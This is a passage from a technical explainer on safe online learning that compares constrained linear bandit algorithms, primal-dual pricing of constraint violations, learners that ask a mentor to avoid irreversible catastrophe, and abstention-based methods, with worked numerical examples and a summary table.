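S-COLTS moves its chosen action towards the safe one until the chosen action is sure to satisfy the limit. E-COLTS occasionally plays random actions to make its estimates good enough for the noisy problem to have a solution. R-COLTS draws noise on the order of log T times per round and uses the draw that has the highest predicted reward. If each draw were favourable a quarter of the time, 32 draws would all be unfavourable about once in 10,000 rounds.

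R-COLTS has the weakest assumption, and its bounds don't depend on any margin. For the app's present plan, the factor 1 + Δ/m in the S-COLTS bound is 21. R-COLTS replaces this factor with 1 but allows violations. For two coordinates, and ignoring constants, its bound on the total violation is about 280 opt-outs above the limit among 10,000 users, where the limit permits 500. Among a million users, the bound is about 2,800 and the limit permits 50,000, so the bound becomes small relative to the limit only in long runs.

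E-COLTS has the term d/m⁴, which is 320,000 for two coordinates (d = 2) even at a margin m of 0.05, the largest the app could have. Its advantage is that it solves only one optimisation problem per round.

### Putting a price on violations

A company that needs to limit only the total cost can usually assume just the Slater condition, which requires some policy to have an expected cost strictly below the limit. This condition retains two parts of the five-part assumption, existence and strictness, but the learner doesn't need to know which policy satisfies it.

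Primal-dual methods give each unit of cost a price λ. The learner plays the action with the highest reward minus λ times cost. After observing a cost C, it changes the price to

λ + η(C − τ)

or to 0 if this is negative. The step size η sets how fast the price reacts. The "primal" part is the choice of action and the "dual" part is the choice of price.

Suppose the app's present plan has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.03, a nightly plan has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.08, and, for simplicity, the learner already knows these figures. The price starts at 0, so the learner chooses the nightly plan, and with η = 0.1 the price rises by an average of 0.003 per user. After about 2,700 users the price reaches 8, and both plans are worth 0.26. From then on the learner switches between the plans, with 40 per cent of users on the nightly one. This is the best mixture of the two, with an average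 cost of 0.05 and an average reward of 0.66.

Before the price reaches 8, the app loses about 80 users more than the limit allows. Each round changes the price by at least η(C − τ), so the total cost above the limit is at most the current price divided by η, here 8/0.1 = 80. If η is of order 1/√T and the price stays bounded, the total violation is of order √T.

The Slater condition is what bounds the right price, λ*. At that price, no policy is worth more than the best permitted reward r*, even if it gets credit for the part of the limit it leaves unused. For a strictly safe policy with reward r₀ and cost c₀, this means r₀ + λ*(τ − c₀) ≤ r*, or

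λ* ≤ (r* − r₀)/(τ − c₀)

For the app's present plan, the bound on the penalty per unit of violation is 0.16/0.02 = 8, which is exactly the right penalty. The ratio of lost reward to margin, which determined the bonus in LC-LUCB, therefore also limits this penalty. Without a strictly safe policy, there is no such bound, and the penalty may have to be very large.

The learner can offset its early violations by aiming below the limit. A target of 0.042 instead of 0.05 means 80 fewer opt-outs over 10,000 users, which is enough to bring the total back to 500. The average reward in the later rounds falls from 0.66 to about 0.60. This works only if some policy has an opt-out rate below 0.042, so the company needs to know something about the margin to choose the target. The lower target also doesn't protect the first 2,100 users, who still get the nightly plan.

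A learner that starts without a safe policy can still estimate the margin, as CV-OPS does, but it may break the limit while searching for a safe policy.

A limit on cumulative cost may also allow a harmful action to be repeated indefinitely. In an example from *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits*, one arm has a reward of 0.5 and no cost, and the other has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If the average cost may not exceed 0.05, the best policy plays the second arm in 5 per cent of rounds. In a trial with 10,000 patients, 500 would be certain to suffer harm, and the average benefit would rise only from 0.5 to 0.525. The same policy would be acceptable if the cost were money from an advertising budget.

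### Asking a helper

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the learner a mentor. When the learner asks for help, the mentor shows what they would do in the current situation, and the learner does it. The learner aims to avoid catastrophe (any irreparable harm) over the whole run almost as reliably as the mentor would, while asking in an ever smaller share of rounds.

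The learner never observes the probability of catastrophe, so it must reuse the mentor's answers in other situations. The paper assumes that an answer remains almost as good in a similar situation. If the learner uses the mentor's answer from one situation in another that is a distance D away, the probability of catastrophe rises by at most L × D. In a later paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar risks of cancer.

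The learner keeps a set of policies that the mentor might be following and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor's answers so far. In each round, it picks a policy at random according to these weights. If the mentor has already answered with the action this policy recommends in a close enough situation, the learner takes that action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks in a random share of the remaining rounds, to keep improving the weights. In the first round it has no earlier answers, so it always asks, and the two-world argument doesn't apply.

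The weights make mistakes rare, and the distance test keeps each mistake small. With situations described by a single number, a million rounds and L = 1, the bounds allow about 100 mistakes, each adding at most about 0.0001 to the probability of catastrophe. The total added risk is about 0.01. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, as do those in the table, where n is the number of coordinates that describe a situation:

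| n | Questions, 2024 method | Added risk, 2024 method | Questions, 2025 method | Added risk, 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of rounds | 0.01 | 3% of rounds | 0.03 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 | 53% | 0.53 |

With ten coordinates, the learner may need help in more than 500,000 of a million rounds, and the bound on risk is close to useless. A helper could run out of time long before the learner stopped needing help, as with handovers in deployed systems.

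The mentor must know a good action in every situation where the learner asks, but doesn't have to know how safe it is or explain the choice. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so if the mentor is careless, the learner will be too. The learner must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn from examples. It doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far apart two situations are.

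Without a restriction on the mentor's policy, the problem is impossible. The proof divides the situations into many small sections and chooses the right action in each independently, so the learner can't use an answer from one section in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. At least 90 per cent of the sections never get a question, and the learner guesses wrongly in about half of these. A wrong action adds only 0.000025 to the risk on average, but after about 450,000 of them the learner's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have avoided it with certainty.

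The 2024 paper left open whether a learner can also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues prove that it can in their 2025 sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same state and then chooses their own actions. If the learner falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, all the reward it loses afterwards counts against it.

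The proof treats a transition to a worse state as a kind of catastrophe. If the learner's total added risk over T rounds is at most ρ for every way of assigning risks, its total reward is at most (T + 1)ρ below the mentor's. In the 2025 method, ρ shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. Unlike in the method of Shi and colleagues, the learner doesn't need a list of the states that each action can lead to, because it uses the mentor's answers to avoid dead ends. But the mentor's actions must have similar effects in similar states.

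Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires heavy computation and a perfect measure of the distance between situations. Such a measure amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has built. A learner that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one won't ask for help, however good the mentor is. Starting with a set of recorded answers could greatly reduce the number of questions.

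Liaw and Plaut's 2026 conference paper removes the mentor but brings back a safe action, since the learner can always abstain. The learner acts within a distance of log T from familiar cases until the data show that acting there is harmful, and it always abstains beyond that distance. For a million rounds the distance is about 13.8, so with L = 1 the loss from a mistake is at most about 14 times the largest possible reward.

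This method needs to know L and the scale of the noise, but not a safety margin. It learns so slowly that, if n = 1, its regret bound becomes lower than the most that always abstaining could lose only after roughly 25 million rounds, even with all constants set to 1. The bound also gets worse when many inputs are far from familiar cases, because the learner then misses any reward it might have gained by acting.

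### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What it must know or assume | Can it break the limit? | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the cost weights | A correct S, and a zero action that costs nothing | Only with a small error probability | Machines with a known maximum effect per unit of action |
| Doubly optimistic play | Some arm is safe, and costs have a known range | Yes, from the first rounds, but it plays unsafe arms only about log T times | Separate options that can't do serious harm in one trial |
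| E-COLTS | Some action has a positive margin | Yes, by a total of order √T | Linear problems where computing time is short |
| R-COLTS | Some action is within the limit | Yes, by a total of order √T | Linear problems where small violations are tolerable |
| Primal-dual methods | Some policy is strictly safe | Yes, in any round; the total excess is of order √T | Budgets and averages |
| Asking a mentor | A reliable mentor, a learnable set of policies, and a measure of similarity | Yes, but the risk added to the mentor's own shrinks in long runs | Supervised work with few relevant features |
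| Abstaining far from familiar cases | Safe abstention, L and the noise scale | It has no separate limit, but can lose reward near familiar cases | Tasks the learner can decline without harm |
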